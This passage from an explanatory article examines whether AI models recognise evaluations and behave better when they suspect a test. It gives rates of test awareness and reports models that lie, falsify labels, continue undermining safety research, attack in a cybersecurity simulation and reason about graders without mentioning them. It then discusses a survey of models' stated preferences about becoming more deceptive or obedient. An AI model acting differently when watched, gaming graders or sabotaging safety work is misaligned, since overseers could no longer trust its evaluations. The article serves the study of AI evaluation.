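Events outside planned tests can also change a developer's assessment. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low". It explains in its Risk Report of August 2026 that recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

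### Models that recognise a test

A model might be honest because it thinks someone is testing it. Suppose a model lies in 10% of situations it believes are real and never lies when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, researchers will see it lie 5% of the time. If a later model has the same tendency but recognises 90% of its tests, researchers will see it lie only 1% of the time, so it will look more honest than the first.

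Researchers usually measure this awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. The rates vary widely with the model and the setting:

| Setting | Model | Runs in which it mentioned a possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's deception tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| The same | Astra | 41.1% |
| The same, maximum reasoning effort | Astra | 50.6% |
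| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The same | Astra | 9.6% |
| Employees' original coding sessions | Several OpenAI models | 0.76% |
| AISI's safety-research tasks | Opus 5 | 9.8% |
| The same, continuing earlier misconduct | Opus 5 | 2.8% |

Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model showed so much awareness and there was so little time for testing. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, also questions whether some of the model's better scores are good news.

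The test awareness Astra expressed can't explain all of its improvement, though. If Astra had mentioned a test about as often as in Apollo's tests overall, and had falsified labels as often as Sol when it didn't mention one, it would have falsified labels in about 18–21% of runs. It actually did so in 0.17%. For test awareness to explain the whole difference, Astra would have had to recognise the test in more than 99% of runs, often without saying so. In the coding simulation, OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

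Models can recognise tests without mentioning it. AISI showed Claude models pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one a synthetic copy, and asked which was which. Opus 4.7 was right 72% of the time, Mythos Preview 84%, Opus 4.8 86%, Mythos 5 88% and Opus 5 95%. The experiment didn't measure how often the models make this distinction unprompted.

The ability by itself also can't explain the differences in misconduct, since Mythos 5 was only slightly better at it than Opus 4.8 but much more likely to continue undermining safety research.

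If a model says less often that it suspects a test, that isn't necessarily reassuring either. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that Anthropic found more of these remarks in Opus 4.8 than in the models just before it. Opus 5 then mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.8, for reasons Anthropic doesn't understand, but the autoencoder still showed signs that the model was thinking about graders without mentioning them.

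Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it decides that nothing it does matters. AISI doesn't yet know how far this explains Astra's attacks in the cybersecurity simulation, where Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. Models from other developers had taken similar actions in real incidents after wrongly calling parts of their environment simulated, so an attack in a simulation may still predict one outside it.

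### What 22 models said about being changed

Even if tests were perfect, honest behaviour in these models wouldn't show that honesty is an attractor, because their developers trained them to be honest. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout its training, from the initial training text to the way graders scored its answers. Comparing developers who want different things from their models may be more informative.

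*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?*, a survey from December 2025, asked 22 models from five developers how much they would want to have more or less of each of 173 traits, including honesty, deceptiveness, intelligence and obedience. The models answered each question five times on a five-point scale. The author rated how aligned each trait was and calculated the correlation between those ratings and each model's answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's preferences matched the ratings perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

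Because models might just prefer pleasant words, the author also calculated the correlations with the effect of each word's pleasantness removed:

| Developer | Models | Correlation with alignment | With the effect of pleasant words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.26 to 0.52 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 0.55 to 0.73 | 0.20 to 0.52 |
| Google | 4 | 0.51 to 0.67 | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 0.60 to 0.62 | 0.32 to 0.33 |
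| xAI | 6 | 0.04 to 0.34 | −0.29 to −0.09 |

The author argues that if alignment were an attractor, all five developers' models should have ended up with similar preferences. The low scores of xAI's Grok models therefore suggest that alignment is a target developers aim at. Scores also rose from Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 (0.62 to 0.72) but fell from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 (0.69 to 0.58) and from Grok 4 to 4.1 (0.27 to 0.04).

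But the models mostly agreed about honesty itself, and all 22 opposed becoming more dishonest or more deceptive. Much of the survey's measure of alignment is willingness to be controlled, with "obedient" and "docile" counted as aligned and "independent" as misaligned. A model that favored independence would get a lower score even if it also favored honesty, so the differences between developers are weak evidence about honesty.

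The agreement is also weak evidence for an attractor, because the models opposed becoming "stupid" and "anxious" too. They may just have been rejecting unpleasant words, or giving the answers every developer rewards. Grok 4.1 was also inconsistent about becoming "more scheming", a trait close to dishonesty. Its answers were strongly against it in one run and strongly in favor in another.

A commenter thought that Grok had been drawn towards the same friendly character as the other models until xAI deliberately trained it away from that character. The author replied that the attractor couldn't be very strong in that case, and the commenter agreed that it might be weak but thought its basin was large. The survey can't settle this, because it compares models after different training and doesn't show how any of them would change if that training stopped.

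Judging honesty by self-report is also circular. An honest model that dislikes deception will say it doesn't want to become more deceptive, but so will a strategic liar or a model that has only learned which answers people approve of.

In one survey, GPT-4o opposed becoming more manipulative or more sycophantic, although users widely criticised it for being both. The survey can't distinguish stable values from trained answers, as its author acknowledges. Newer models also question their own self-reports. In interviews about its own circumstances, Opus 5 warned in 97% of its answers that its self-reports were unreliable. Anthropic thinks the model may have picked up this warning from its training data rather than from insight into itself.

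As a better experiment, the author proposes asking a model whether it wants a particular change and then trying to train that change into it. If models that object to becoming more deceptive are also harder to make deceptive, their stated preferences would have some connection to how they respond to training. Researchers would need to compare models with similar amounts of earlier honesty training, since that training could produce both the objection and the resistance.
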